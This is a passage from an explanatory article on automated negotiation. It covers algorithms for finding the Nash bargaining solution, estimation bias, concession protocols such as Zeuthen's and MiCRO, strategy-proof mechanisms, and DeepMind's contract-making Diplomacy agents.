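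5. Project the result back onto the set of valid lotteries, by moving to the nearest list of numbers that are not negative and add up to 1.
6. Return to step 2 with a smaller multiple, and at the end keep the best lottery found along the way.

(The original formula puts utilities where step 3 has gains. The difference is the same for every deal, and the projection removes it.)

In the four-deal example, equal probabilities give A an expected gain of 5.75 and B an expected gain of 4.25, for a product of 24.4. The scores are 2.32 for P, 2.22 for Q, 1.99 for R and 1.46 for T. With a multiple of 0.5, the projection sets T's probability to zero and leaves about 40 per cent for P, 35 for Q and 24 for R, which raises the product to 28.8. A second step, with the multiple divided by √2, raises it to 29.1 by shifting probability from P, which had been given too much, to Q and R. Later steps reduce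 R's probability to zero and approach the lottery of P and Q.

We can also use the scores to decide when to stop. For any lottery, the probability-weighted average score of its deals equals the number of agents. Because g is concave, no lottery's log product can exceed the current one by more than the highest score minus the number of agents. At the start of the example, this limit is 2.32 − 2 = 0.32, and the true shortfall is 0.22. At the best lottery, P and Q both score exactly 2, R scores 1.85 and T scores 1.33, so the limit is 0 and no further improvement is possible.

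Li and colleagues prove that after T steps, the best log product found falls short of the maximum by at most

u_max × N × √m / (κ × √(T + 1)),

where u_max is the largest utility, N is the number of agents, m is the number of deals and κ is a fixed margin by which every deal must beat no deal for every agent. The error thus shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, and halving the guaranteed error takes four times as many steps. This is a worst-case guarantee and a very cautious one. In the four-deal example it would take about 31 million steps to guarantee a product within one per cent of the best, so in practice a program should rely on the stopping test.

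Requiring a positive margin κ is a strong assumption, because a single deal that leaves one agent exactly at its no-deal payoff reduces κ to zero and removes the guarantee. The scores divide by expected gains, so when a gain is close to zero, the scores become huge and the next step can land anywhere. Dropping deals that give any agent a very small gain restores the guarantee, but it also removes deals such as the one worth (20, 0), which can be part of the best lottery.

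The method also needs a table with every agent's utility for every deal. That is feasible for 100,000 joint plans, but Diplomacy has too many possible contracts, so DeepMind's agents score only a sample.

Concavity depends on the agents sharing one random draw. Consider two agents who want to go to the same concert. Bach is worth 2 to the first agent and 1 to the second, and Stravinsky is worth 1 to the first and 2 to the second. Both get 0 if they go to different concerts or reach no deal. If one coin toss decides for both, each expects 1.5, and the Nash product is 2.25. If each tosses its own coin, they go to different concerts half the time, so each expects 0.75, and the product is 0.56. Without a shared draw, their best option is to settle on one concert, for a product of 2. The Nash product then has two separate peaks, one for each concert, with a dip between them. Li and colleagues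 note that their convergence proof does not cover this case.

### How estimation error misleads the search

The search so far assumes that the utilities are exact. In practice they are often estimates, and a search for the highest product tends to select deals whose estimated utilities are too high.

Errors in estimating an agent's gain distort the Nash product most when the gain is small, as with B's gain of 1 from P. When there are many candidates, the deals that rank highest because of such errors will therefore often be lopsided ones that give some agent almost nothing. That agent may actually be worse off than with no deal.

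Even when all the estimates are equally accurate, the deal with the highest estimate tends to look better than it is. Suppose that 100 deals all have a true Nash product of 20, and that each estimate has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 10 per cent. The highest estimate will be about 25 on average. With 10 deals it would be about 23, and with 10,000 almost 28. Searching more widely can still find a better deal, but it also tends to inflate the highest estimate more.

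The standard remedy is to use one set of simulations to select a handful of promising deals, then score those again with fresh simulations and choose by the second score. Luck in the first round doesn't carry over to the second. It also helps to drop any deal from which some agent's estimated gain is no larger than the likely error. Running more simulations reduces the error too, but halving it takes four times as many. Li and colleagues estimated each payoff in their tables from 200 simulated games of Deal or No Deal, and from 2,000 games in an experiment with a simpler trading game.

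### The Nash solution as a guide to training

Those tables come from a training method called Policy Space Response Oracles, or PSRO, which builds up a population of strategies for each player. It starts with one strategy per player, such as acting at random. The program plays the strategies against each other and records the average payoffs in a table. A solver then turns the table into a probability distribution over the strategies. Each player trains a new strategy to do as well as possible against opponents drawn from that distribution and adds it to its population. The cycle then repeats.

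The choice of solver determines which opponents an agent learns to face. Equilibrium solvers prepare it for self-interested opponents. Li and colleagues proposed using the Nash bargaining solution, so that agents train against opponents who behave as if they had struck a good deal. The Nash lottery may include strategies that a player would rather abandon, so they also tried a version that considers only correlated equilibria. These are lotteries in which a shared device recommends a strategy to each player and nobody gains by ignoring the recommendation. In the concert game, the correlated equilibrium with the highest Nash product is the shared coin toss. Neither agent would want to ignore the result, because that would mean going to the other concert alone.

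The trading game was a three-player version of Colored Trails. Players stand on a board of coloured tiles and spend chips of matching colours to move towards a flag. Two proposers each offer a trade to a responder, who accepts one or neither. A player loses 25 points for each tile between its final position and the flag and gets 10 for each chip it has left. Its utility is the improvement over its starting score. The researchers measured wasted opportunities as the distance between the agents' results and the Pareto frontier on boards held out from training. The solver that used the Nash solution over joint strategies came closest to the frontier, 3 points closer than the next best, and solvers based on the Nash solution took five of the top six places.

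The researchers also compared 16 solvers across 12 other small games. In Sheriff, a game of smuggling and bribery, the Nash and total-utility solvers achieved much higher total utility than most of the others. In a cooperative version of bridge, the Nash solvers were again among the closest to the best possible result. For competitive games such as poker, they recommend equilibrium-seeking solvers instead. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, there is no surplus to share, so the Nash product can't identify a deal that benefits both sides.

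### Trials with people

Li and colleagues then tested agents against people in Deal or No Deal. The players took turns proposing a division, up to five times each, and got nothing if they ran out of turns. The researchers recruited participants online and paid them 10 cents a point on top of a fixed fee. One group of 217 people played 483 games against each other, and another group of 129 played 547 games against five agents, with each person facing each agent at most once.

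One agent, the independent learner, had trained by playing against itself with a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. The researchers picked the other four from a pool of more than 100 PSRO agents, choosing two for competitiveness, one for cooperation and one for fairness. To choose a move, each of these four used a neural network to estimate the other player's hidden values, simulated ways the game could continue, and favoured moves that led to good endings. The cooperative and fair agents judged an ending by the product of the two players' scores. One competitive agent counted only its own score, and the other also penalised inequality.

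| Agent | People's average score | Agent's average score | Average of the two | Nash score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent learner | 5.86 | 6.50 | 6.18 | 38.12 |
| Competitive 1 | 5.14 | 5.49 | 5.30 | 28.10 |
| Competitive 2 | 6.00 | 5.54 | 5.76 | 33.13 |
| Cooperative | 6.71 | 6.17 | 6.44 | 41.35 |
| Fair | 7.39 | 5.98 | 6.69 | 44.23 |

Social welfare in the study is the average of the two scores. People playing each other averaged 6.93 (95 per cent confidence interval 6.72 to 7.14). Only the fair agent came close, at 6.69 (6.34 to 7.01). The Nash scores in the table are almost exactly the products of the two average scores. Multiplying the average scores for pairs of people gives about 48, so the fair agent's Nash score was about 8 per cent below the human level.

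The comparison probably makes the agents look slightly better than they were. Each game had a 120-second limit, and the researchers left out games that ran over it. This removed 15.2 per cent of the games against agents and 6.3 per cent of those between people. The agents waited about 10 seconds before each move, which may have caused some of this difference.

The two agents that used the Nash product in their search had the highest Nash scores, but we can't tell from the trial whether the product was the cause. They had also trained against different mixtures of opponents, and the researchers had selected them for cooperation or fairness. The trial also didn't test the Nash solver that did so well in Colored Trails. The fair agent trained with a solver that spreads probability widely among correlated equilibria, and the cooperative agent trained with one that weights all strategies equally.

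An owner might also object that the fair agent gave too much away. People playing against it scored 1.4 points more than it did, and more than they scored against each other. The independent learner earned its owner half a point more than the fair agent did, mostly at the other side's expense. That advantage disappears when two independent learners play each other. In simulated games, they averaged 4.85 each, while two fair agents averaged 6.52. When the two types met, the independent learner got 6.96 and the fair agent 5.47. An owner choosing between these two agents therefore does better with the one the opponent isn't using.

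### Training a model to output the solution

*Differentiable Normative Guidance for Nash Bargaining Solution Recovery* replaces the search with a neural network that takes a description of two agents and produces a pair of utilities close to the Nash solution. Training the network on records of human negotiations would only teach it to imitate the deals people make, so the paper trains it on examples but steers its output towards a higher Nash product.

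Three numbers describe each agent: its no-deal payoff, its budget and the weight of its priorities. A graph attention network, which learns how much each agent's situation should affect the reading of the other's, condenses these into a summary of 64 numbers. A diffusion model, the kind of network used in many image generators, then starts from random noise and removes it in 10 to 15 steps, guided by the summary, until a pair of utilities remains. In roughly the last quarter to two fifths of the process, the program also moves the estimate in the direction that reduces

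The deal with the highest Nash product can be approximated by minimizing the loss −α Σ log(s(uᵢ − dᵢ) + ε) + β Σ s(dᵢ − uᵢ + δ) + γ s(u₁² + u₂² − r²), where s(z) = log(1 + eᶻ), uᵢ is agent i's utility from the deal, and dᵢ is its utility if no deal is reached. The first term is a smoothed version of the negative log of the Nash product. The second penalizes deals that give an agent less than dᵢ + δ, and the third penalizes utility pairs outside a circle of radius r.

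The first sum rewards a high Nash product, and the second penalises utilities at or below the no-deal payoff. The last term penalises utilities outside a circle of radius r, which stands in for the edge of the feasible set. The other Greek letters are constants that set the strength of each term and prevent numerical problems.

The function s smoothly approximates the gain, or zero if the gain is negative. Near the no-deal point, the slope of the plain logarithm grows without limit, which is why Li and colleagues have to assume a margin. With s, the slope stays moderate everywhere and still points in the right direction when an agent is below its no-deal payoff. Even so, the estimates drifted by up to 3 units, with utilities between 0 and 1, until the researchers capped them at each step.

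Because of the smoothing, s runs only from 0.69 to 1.31 for gains between 0 and 1, so the first sum penalises small gains less than the true Nash product does. Suppose the no-deal payoffs are 0.4 and 0.05 and the feasible set is a quarter circle of radius 1. The Nash solution is about (0.80, 0.60). Maximising the first sum alone leads to about (0.73, 0.68), which has a Nash product about 5 per cent lower and gives less to the agent with the higher no-deal payoff.

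One of the paper's three datasets consists of 25,000 synthetic pairs of agents, for which a numerical solver can find the exact Nash solution. The other two, CaSiNo and Deal or No Deal, record human negotiations. In CaSiNo, people divide food, water and firewood for a camping trip. "Nash efficiency" is the average Nash product of a method's outputs as a percentage of the average for the Nash solution.

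| Method | Synthetic | CaSiNo | Deal or No Deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained to predict the recorded deals | 40.10 | 0.03 | 61.83 |
| Diffusion without guidance | 24.29 | 5.64 | 67.47 |
| Diffusion, corrected once at the end | 50.55 | 5.90 | 65.72 |
| Diffusion with guidance at every step | 59.29 | 45.66 | 88.12 |
| Diffusion with guidance in the late steps | 99.45 | 54.24 | 88.67 |

No output left an agent below its no-deal payoff when guidance was applied late, compared with about 6 per cent of the synthetic outputs without guidance. The early estimates are mostly noise, so pushing them towards a high Nash product sends the process in the wrong direction.

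The 99.45 per cent on synthetic data is a success, but the problem is easy. When the feasible set is a quarter circle, a program that knows both no-deal payoffs can find the Nash solution by trying points along the arc, without any training.

The figures for human data are harder to trust. Dividing the guided model's average Nash product by its efficiency gives a benchmark of 0.5 for both CaSiNo and Deal or No Deal. This is exactly the highest product on a quarter circle of radius 1 when failing to agree is worth 0, which suggests that the percentages compare deals with an idealised curve rather than with the best division of the actual items. If utilities are scores divided by 10, the division of the book, hats and balls described above, with scores of 10 and 9, would be worth 1 and 0.9. That point lies well outside the circle, so the guidance would steer the model away from a deal that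 the players could make. On the same scale, the pairs of people in the study by Li and colleagues would have an efficiency of roughly 96 per cent, higher than the guided model's.

The researchers also chose the guidance settings based on results on the test data, which tends to inflate the scores. The best step size was the largest one they tried, so a larger one might have done better. They acknowledge that their measure of distance from the Pareto-optimal edge penalises only points beyond it, so it doesn't register outputs that fall short. The method handles only two agents and requires their no-deal payoffs and priorities as inputs. It also outputs utilities rather than a deal, so someone still has to find a division of the items that produces them. Because the books and hats can't be split, there may not be one.

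## Protocols by which agents settle on the deal

A search can find the deal with the highest Nash product, but the deal takes effect only when every agent accepts it. To get that acceptance, a designer can either have a central chooser collect the agents' utilities, compute the Nash solution and announce it, or let the agents exchange offers until they agree.

### A central chooser or an exchange of offers

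A central chooser needs little communication. In the four-deal example, agents A and B would each send it five numbers, their utilities for the four deals and for no deal, and it would send back Q. But the agents have to trust the chooser to calculate correctly and keep their numbers private, and the chooser has to rely on the utilities they report. If the chooser breaks down, the agents get no deal.

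In *Consenting Agents*, the text of a 1993 lecture, Rosenschein and Zlotkin imagine companies such as IBM and Apple meeting to set a standard for how their handheld assistants will schedule appointments with each other. The companies might want the standard to be efficient, simple and stable (no company gains by programming a different strategy). They might also want it to work without a central decision-maker and to give no agent a special role. In *Mechanisms for Automated Negotiation in State Oriented Domains*, Zlotkin and Rosenschein add that if one agent has to coordinate, the agents first need a way to choose it, and that procedure may need a coordinator too.

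The rules also affect whether agents have a reason to bluff. In the lecture's example, a telephone collects bids from competing carriers for each long-distance call and picks the lowest. If the phone pays the winner its own bid, a carrier that could profitably carry the call for 18 cents a minute might bid 21 and lose to a rival that bids 20. If the phone pays the winner the second-lowest bid, no carrier can do better than to bid the lowest price it would accept. This method doesn't work for two agents that need each other's consent, because there is no rival bid to set the price.

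Agents that exchange offers don't need a central chooser, but they have to send more messages, and each agent has to work out what to offer next. How much an agent must know about the others depends on its strategy.

### Conceding step by step

The lecture slides *Bilateral Negotiation* (Endriss, 2006) describe the standard protocol for two agents, a four-step procedure that Rosenschein and Zlotkin named the monotonic concession protocol.

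1. Both agents propose a deal at the same time.
2. If an agent likes the other's proposal at least as much as its own, the other's proposal becomes the deal. If this is true of both agents, a coin toss picks one of the two proposals.
3. Otherwise, each agent either repeats its proposal or concedes, which means proposing a deal that is better for the other agent than its last proposal was.
4. If neither agent concedes, the talks end with no deal. If at least one does, they return to step 2.

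With a finite list of deals, the agents can't keep conceding forever. Each can check that the other's concession is real by seeing whether the new offer raises its own utility. Delay doesn't reduce the value of a deal here, unlike in the alternating-offers model with discounting. The agents concede because the talks end without a deal if neither does.

The protocol doesn't say who should concede. The Danish economist Frederik Zeuthen proposed an answer in 1930, based on each agent's willingness to risk conflict:

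(utility of own offer − utility of the other's offer) / (utility of own offer − no-deal payoff).

Under Zeuthen's strategy, each agent starts by proposing its favourite deal. Each agent has a ratio, which is what it would lose by accepting the other's offer divided by what it would lose if the talks failed. This ratio is the highest probability of failure at which the agent would still rather insist on its own offer than accept the other's. The agent with the lower ratio concedes just enough to make the other agent's ratio the lower one. If the ratios are equal, both concede.

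In the four-deal example, A starts with P and B starts with R. Accepting R would reduce A's gain from 12 to 2, so A's ratio is 10/12. Accepting P would reduce B's gain from 7 to 1, so B's ratio is 6/7.

| Round | A offers | B offers | A's ratio | B's ratio | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | P | R | 0.833 | 0.857 | A concedes |
| 2 | Q | R | 0.667 | 0.286 | B concedes |
| 3 | Q | Q | 0 | 0 | Agreement on Q |

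A moves to Q because Q is the best deal for A that makes B the next to concede. B then moves to Q too, because its only other concessions, T and P, are worse for B.

### Why concessions lead to the highest product

Harsanyi (1956), in *Approaches to the Bargaining Problem Before and After the Theory of Games*, connected Zeuthen's strategy to the Nash solution. Let x_A and x_B be the current offers, and let g_A and g_B be the agents' gains from a deal. A concedes when

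(g_A(x_A) − g_A(x_B)) / g_A(x_A) ≤ (g_B(x_B) − g_B(x_A)) / g_B(x_B).

Multiplying out and cancelling leaves

g_A(x_A) × g_B(x_A) ≤ g_A(x_B) × g_B(x_B).

The left side is the Nash product of A's offer and the right side is the Nash product of B's, so the agent whose offer has the lower product concedes. In round 1, A's offer P has a product of 12 and B's offer R has 14, so A concedes. In round 2, A's new offer Q has 30 and R still has 14, so B concedes.

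The agents also can't settle too early on a worse deal. Suppose a single deal N has the highest product. When an agent has to concede, N is always enough of a concession, since its product is higher than that of the other agent's offer. The agent picks the best deal for itself that is enough of a concession, so it never offers anything it likes less than N. The accepted offer is therefore at least as good as N for the agent that made it. It is also at least as good as N for the agent that accepts it, because that agent likes it at least as much as its own last offer. Since N is Pareto-optimal, the accepted deal must give both agents exactly what N does.

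Harsanyi also argued that rational agents would use Zeuthen's strategy, and Endriss sets out the argument in the slides. If B will reject A's offer with probability p, A expects (1 − p) × g_A(x_A) from standing firm and g_A(x_B) from giving in. A should give in when p exceeds A's ratio. But p depends on B's calculation, which depends on what A will do. Harsanyi avoided this circularity by assuming that both agents follow identical rules, that each correctly estimates the other's probability of refusing, and that an agent is never less likely to refuse when it would lose more by giving in. Under these assumptions, the agent with the lower ratio gives in.

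Saraydar (1965), in *Zeuthen's Theory of Bargaining*, objects that the bargainers in this argument consider only total capitulation and "almost perversely ignore" the concessions already made. In round 1, for example, A calculates its ratio as if its only alternative to P were to accept R, which is worth 4 to A, but it then offers Q, which is worth 8. Schelling (1959), in *For the Abandonment of Symmetry in the Theory of Cooperative Games*, denies that rational expectations justify the argument's assumption that both sides behave alike.

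These objections weaken Zeuthen's strategy as a prediction of what bargainers will do, but they matter less to a designer who can program both agents to follow it. Agents with different owners have to be made to follow it, and *Bargaining via Weber's law* (2024) points out that Zeuthen's scheme needs an external arbiter to force the players to take the required steps. A platform can reject illegal moves, but it can't tell whose turn it is to concede without knowing both agents' utilities.

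### Where the process breaks down

Agents need the same information as a central chooser. To concede, an agent must know which deals the other would prefer, and to compare the ratios, it must know the other's utilities and no-deal payoff. False claims also work as they do with a central chooser. If A falsely claims a no-deal payoff of 7, B can no longer propose R and starts with Q. A's ratio is then 0.857 and B's is 0.8, so B concedes and A gets P.

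An agent may also refuse to concede when its turn comes. If B insists on R in round 2, A doesn't concede either, because A has the higher ratio. The talks end without a deal, and B loses the gain of 5 it would have had from Q. Refusing therefore leaves an agent worse off as long as the other agent sticks to the strategy.

An agent can gain by standing firm when the ratios are equal. Suppose only P and T are available, with A proposing P and B proposing T. Both ratios are 0.75, so both agents should concede, and a coin toss would then decide between the two deals. But one concession is enough for a deal, so if A expects B to concede, A does better by standing firm and getting P for certain. B can reason the same way, and if both stand firm they get nothing.

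In Endriss's remedy, each agent chooses at random whether to concede in this situation, with probabilities that leave the other nothing to gain by changing its strategy. This makes the strategy stable, but the agents lose some good deals. With P and T, each agent concedes 40 per cent of the time, so the talks fail 36 per cent of the time. The expected gains are 4.8 for A and 1.6 for B, compared with 7.5 and 2.5 from a coin toss.

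Schelling argues that any symmetrical negotiation with a deadline has a similar last step. If both sides need the same short time to record an offer, they have the same last moment to change their offers, and each must then act without seeing what the other does. Either side can force this silent final round by refusing to agree earlier.

The rules for that round can change the whole negotiation. If the agents keep the items they have agreed on by the deadline and lose only the disputed ones, an agent loses nothing by claiming a disputed item, since giving it up would also leave the agent without it. Schelling concludes that both sides would claim everything and end up with nothing.

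### Product-maximising mechanisms

Zlotkin and Rosenschein call a protocol a Product Maximizing Mechanism if it treats all agents alike and has an equilibrium in which the agents agree on a deal with the highest Nash product. The designers choose this property when they agree on the protocol, so the agents don't have to decide whether to maximise the product while they negotiate.

In the one-step protocol, the simplest of these mechanisms, each agent submits one deal. The deal with the higher product wins, and a coin toss breaks ties. An agent's best strategy is to find the deals with the highest product and submit the one it likes best. In the four-deal example, if A submitted P, B's Q would win. If only P and T were available, A would submit P, B would submit T, and the coin toss would give them expected gains of 7.5 and 2.5, with no risk of ending without a deal. The protocol avoids the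 problem of the last concession, but something still has to compare the products, which requires knowing both agents' utilities.

When deals tie, Zlotkin and Rosenschein's mechanisms choose the one with the highest sum of utilities, and pick at random if the sums are also equal. Between P and T, this rule selects P, where the gains total 13 instead of 7. But if B's developer recorded B's utilities in units one tenth the size, the totals would be 22 for P and 43 for T, and the rule would select T. The tie-break therefore requires the agents' utilities to be on a common scale, which Zlotkin and Rosenschein explicitly assume.

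Their mechanisms also use lotteries, usually to decide which agent performs which part of a joint plan. In one example, two robots rearrange blocks. Each could reach its goal alone in two operations, but reaching both goals takes eight, split into one role of two operations and another of six. Robot 1 is willing to perform up to three operations to reach its goal, and robot 2 up to six.

If robot 1 takes the easier role, it gains 1 and robot 2 gains nothing, so the Nash product is zero. If they swap roles, robot 1 loses 3. The Nash solution is a lottery that gives robot 1 the easier role with probability 7/8. Robot 1's expected effort is then 2.5 and robot 2's is 5.5, so each has an expected gain of 0.5. The agreement has to be binding, because one time in eight robot 1 draws the harder role and would do better by backing out.

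Robot 2 does more of the expected work only because it values its goal more. It could reduce its expected cost to 5.25 by claiming the goal is worth 5.5. But if both robots understated their values by 0.6, the stated values would total less than the cost of 8, and they would miss a worthwhile deal.

Agents can also lie about their tasks. In an example from Endriss's slides, Ann and Bob both have letters for the same two addresses. A round trip from the post office costs 4 to the left address and 2 to the right one, so working alone would cost each of them 6. If they split the work, whoever goes right saves 4 and whoever goes left saves 2. Both ways of splitting it give the same product of savings, and if they toss a coin, each can expect to save 3. But if Bob hides his letter for the right address, he appears to save nothing by going left. The only solution is then to send him right, where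 he also delivers the hidden letter and is certain to save 4.

Zlotkin and Rosenschein (1996), in *Mechanism design for automated negotiation, and its application to task oriented domains*, found a class of problems in which such lies never benefit the liar. The agents use all-or-nothing deals, in which a lottery decides who does all the work. Costs must be concave, meaning that an extra task adds no more cost to a long list of tasks than to a short one. If Ann and Bob are honest, each does everything with probability 1/2, at an expected cost of 3. If Bob hides his letter, his chance of doing everything falls to 1/3, but when Ann does the work, he has to deliver the hidden letter himself. This raises his expected cost to 3.33. When costs are less restricted, agents can often gain by inventing tasks, even without full information about the other agent's goals.

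### Concessions in larger groups

With three or more agents, a proposal that is better for one opponent may be worse for another, so it is unclear what counts as a concession. *Monotonic Concession Protocols for Multilateral Negotiation* (Endriss, 2006) compares seven definitions. If a concession must be better for every other agent, the others can verify it together, but negotiation may reach a point where nobody can concede. If it only has to be better for one of them, somebody can always concede, but an agent could alternate between two proposals forever. A third definition requires a concession to increase the product of the other agents' utilities, which no single agent can check without knowing the others' utilities.

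Zeuthen's strategy becomes less reliable with more than two agents. One extension calculates each agent's ratio using the current proposal that is worst for that agent. Endriss gives an example with no-deal payoffs of 0, in which three agents propose deals worth (10, 9, 9), (8, 10, 5) and (8, 5, 10). The ratios are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.5, so under this rule agent 1, which has the lowest, should concede. But its proposal has a payoff product of 810, compared with 400 for each of the others, and no concession it could make would make it another agent's turn to concede.

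Another extension requires the agent whose proposal has the lowest product to concede. This would work in that example, but it can fail elsewhere because everyone may accept a proposal before the products have risen far enough. The one-step protocol extends to groups without these problems. Every agent submits a deal, and the protocol picks at random among those with the highest product.

### Conceding without a model of the opponent

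An agent using MiCRO (Minimal Concession in Reply to new Offers) doesn't need to know anyone else's utilities. De Jonge introduced this strategy in 2022 for two agents who take turns. Aguilera-Luzon, de Jonge and Larrosa (2025), in *MiCRO for Multilateral Negotiations*, explain that the agent ranks all deals from best to worst and starts by proposing the best. It proposes the next deal only if the opponent has made at least as many different proposals as it has. Otherwise, it repeats one of its earlier proposals at random. It accepts any offer at least as good as the worst one it is currently willing to make, and never proposes or accepts a deal worth less to it than its no-deal payoff.

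In the four-deal example, A proposes P and B replies with R. A has now received as many proposals as it has made, so it moves to its second choice, Q. B's next proposal would also have been Q, so B accepts.

MiCRO reaches the Nash solution here, but it can't always do so because it uses only each agent's ranking of the deals. In the earlier example that changed A's utilities but not its ranking, the Nash solution moved to P, but two MiCRO agents would still agree on Q. Adding copies of a deal can also change MiCRO's outcome, though it doesn't change the Nash solution. If P came in four versions that differed only in a detail neither agent cared about, A could propose all four while B worked down its list through R, Q and T, and B would then accept P.

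MiCRO has nevertheless done well in the Automated Negotiating Agents Competition. It came 9th of 19 in 2022, but a later analysis found that it formed the best equilibrium among the submitted agents. In 2023 it came 2nd of 15. Its developers don't recommend it for practical use. They treat its success as a sign that the competition's test problems may be too simple to reward more sophisticated strategies.

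Aguilera-Luzon and colleagues extended MiCRO to larger groups by having each agent match the number of proposals made by its least active opponent. If it matched the most active opponent instead, two MiCRO agents could keep conceding to each other while a stubborn third agent waited for a deal that suited it. They also count accepting a new offer as a concession. Otherwise, one agent could keep accepting an offer that another kept rejecting, and no agent would make a new one.

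They tested this version in three-agent negotiations against the winners of the 2015, 2017 and 2018 competitions, using ten scenarios from 2015 and every combination of agents and roles. The table shows utilities on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Agent | Average utility (± standard error) | Average utility when agreeing | Agreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiCRO | 81.40 ± 0.35 | 87.53 | 92.62% |
| AgreeableAgent (2018) | 80.46 ± 0.32 | 81.70 | 98.33% |
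| PonPoko (2017) | 79.59 ± 0.40 | 88.07 | 89.64% |
| Atlas3 (2015) | 75.84 ± 0.31 | 76.51 | 99.00% |

MiCRO had the highest average, though its lead over AgreeableAgent may not be statistically significant. It reached fewer agreements than AgreeableAgent and Atlas3 but got more from each one.

If three owners each had to choose one of these four agents, all choosing MiCRO would be an equilibrium, with an average utility of 83.7 each, and all choosing PonPoko would be another, with 74.6 each. When two MiCRO agents met one PonPoko, both types did worse than in either equilibrium, with the MiCRO agents averaging 63.1 and PonPoko 61.5. MiCRO is therefore a much safer choice for an owner who expects the others to use it too.

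These scores measure what each agent got for itself, so they don't show how close the deals came to the Nash solution. Zheng, Dai and colleagues made that comparison for a different method, in which several agents exchange offers over several issues without any information about each other's utilities. They proved that the method converges and that rational agents have no incentive to deviate from it. In simulations on randomly generated problems, the outcomes were quite close to the Nash solution.

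## A worked case: contracts in the board game Diplomacy

Kramár and colleagues built agents for Diplomacy, a game with far too many possible deals to list. The agents set no-deal payoffs, estimate utilities, search for a good deal and get another player to accept it. Diplomacy's rules let players break their promises, but the researchers made every agreement binding in the experiments described here, so the results depend only on how well the agents find and settle on deals.

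### The game

Seven players compete on a map of Europe divided into provinces. Thirty-four of the provinces are supply centres, and a player wins by owning more than half of them. Owning more centres lets a player build more units, which are armies and fleets. Each turn, the players write an order for each of their units and reveal their orders at the same time. There are no dice, so the orders and the rules determine the next position.

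Only one unit can occupy a province, and all units are equally strong. A unit can hold its position, move to a neighbouring province or support another unit by adding to its strength. *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (Anthony, Eccles et al., 2020) gives an example. France orders its unit in Paris to move to Burgundy, and Germany orders its unit in Munich to do the same. The two are equally strong, so neither gets in. If a French unit in Marseilles supports the move from Paris, France has two units against one and takes Burgundy. But if Italy attacks Marseilles from Piedmont, the unit there can't give its support, and the French and German units block each other again. Germany therefore needs Italy's help to keep France out.

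In the standard game, players talk in private before each round of orders, often about arrangements like this one. In a variant called No-Press Diplomacy, they can't communicate at all. Kramár and colleagues' agents play a version in between, exchanging structured proposals instead of sentences.

An action in Diplomacy is a full set of orders for a player's units, so a player chooses from at least 10²¹ actions each turn, compared with fewer than 100 legal moves in chess.

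### The silent agents underneath

Kramár and colleagues added a negotiation procedure to agents that Anthony and colleagues had trained for the silent game, rather than training agents to negotiate. Each agent has two neural networks. Given a position, the policy network gives the probability that a player will choose each action, and the value network estimates each player's chance of winning. Anthony and colleagues first trained both networks to imitate human games, then improved them through reinforcement learning.

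To choose its orders, a silent agent uses a procedure called Sampled Best Response.

1. Draw a set of candidate actions from the agent's own policy.
2. Draw several combinations of orders for the other six players from theirs.
3. For each candidate, work out the next position under each combination, and average the value network's estimates of the agent's chance of winning.
4. Play the candidate with the highest average.

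Every candidate faces the same sampled opponents, so an unusually favourable draw helps all of them and has less effect on which one ranks highest.

The value network also supplies the utilities for bargaining. An agent's utility for a contract is its estimated chance of winning if both sides carry it out. Every agent uses the same networks, so Germany's program can estimate Italy's chance of winning as easily as its own, and no agent has to report its utilities.

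### Contracts and the two protocols

A contract restricts what two players may do on the next turn. If Aᵢ is the set of actions available to player i, a contract between players i and j is a pair (Rᵢ, Rⱼ), where Rᵢ is the subset of Aᵢ that player i may still choose from and Rⱼ is the same for player j. A loose contract might forbid one player from moving a certain unit into Burgundy but leave that player's other units unrestricted. The strictest kind leaves each player exactly one action. In the example above, Germany and Italy could sign a contract that fixes all their orders for the turn, including Germany's move to Burgundy and Italy's attack on Marseilles.

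To simulate a player who is keeping a contract, the program sets the probability of every forbidden action to zero and scales up the rest. If a policy gives three actions probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the contract rules out the first, the other two get 0.6 and 0.4.

The researchers tested two protocols. In the Mutual Proposal protocol, each pair of players has only one possible contract, and it takes effect if both propose it. In Diplomacy, this contract was a peace treaty. A player breaks the peace if one of its units tries to enter a province that the other player occupies, enters or stays in a supply centre that the other owns, or helps another unit do either. A player can be at peace with several others at once.

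The Propose-Choose protocol uses contracts that fix every order of both players. Each agent may propose one contract to each of the others. Each then chooses one of the contracts it has made or received, and two agents have a deal only if they choose the same one. An agent can also indicate that it would accept either its own proposal to a partner or that partner's proposal to it. If both agents do this but rank the two contracts differently, the protocol picks one at random. Since each agent can choose only one contract, seven players can form at most three deals a turn.

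### Deciding whether to make peace

Under the Mutual Proposal protocol, agents use Restriction Simulation Sampling to decide whether to propose a treaty. Suppose Germany is deciding whether to offer Italy peace. It simulates the next turn many times without a treaty, drawing each player's orders from that player's policy, and averages its own estimated chance of winning. It then does the same with the treaty in force and offers peace if the second average is higher.

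The second set of simulations reuses the orders from the first and redraws only the German and Italian orders that would break the peace. If neither player attacks the other in a simulation, the outcome is the same in both sets and adds no noise to the comparison.

Each agent considers only its own chance of winning, so this method doesn't calculate a Nash product. Calculating one would make little difference, because when there is only one possible deal, the Nash rule selects it if both agents gain, which is also when both agents propose it.

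The method evaluates each treaty as if it were the only one signed. An agent may therefore sign several treaties that each look worthwhile but together leave it few useful moves.

### Searching for a full contract

In Propose-Choose, a player must search for a contract to propose, as when Germany looks for one to offer Italy. Kramár and colleagues designed a method for this search called Mutually Beneficial Deal Sampling.

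1. Sample actions. The program draws N possible actions for Germany and N for Italy from the policy network. It also draws M combinations of orders to represent what the other players might do.

2. Estimate the no-deal values. For each of the two countries, the program finds the sampled action that gives that country the best chance of winning. It then simulates the turn with both countries taking those actions. The resulting chances of winning, q_G for Germany and q_I for Italy, are the first estimates of what they get without a deal.

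3. Shortlist the actions. The program scores each of Germany's sampled actions by

   Q_G + β × (q_G / q_I) × Q_I,

   where Q_G and Q_I are the two countries' average chances of winning if Germany takes that action, and β is a number between 0 and 1. It keeps the K actions with the highest scores, and it shortlists K actions for Italy by a metric that also combines both countries' chances.

4. Pair them up. Each German action on the shortlist combined with each Italian one makes a candidate contract, which gives K² contracts.

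5. Simulate each contract. The program fixes the orders of both countries, takes the other players' orders from its sample, and averages the value network's estimates for Germany and Italy.

6. Score each contract by its Nash product, (v_G − q_G) × (v_I − q_I), where v_G and v_I are the estimates from step 5. Any negative gain counts as zero.

7. Update the no-deal values to allow for the deals that each country could make with somebody else, and score the contracts again.

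8. Propose the contract with the highest score.

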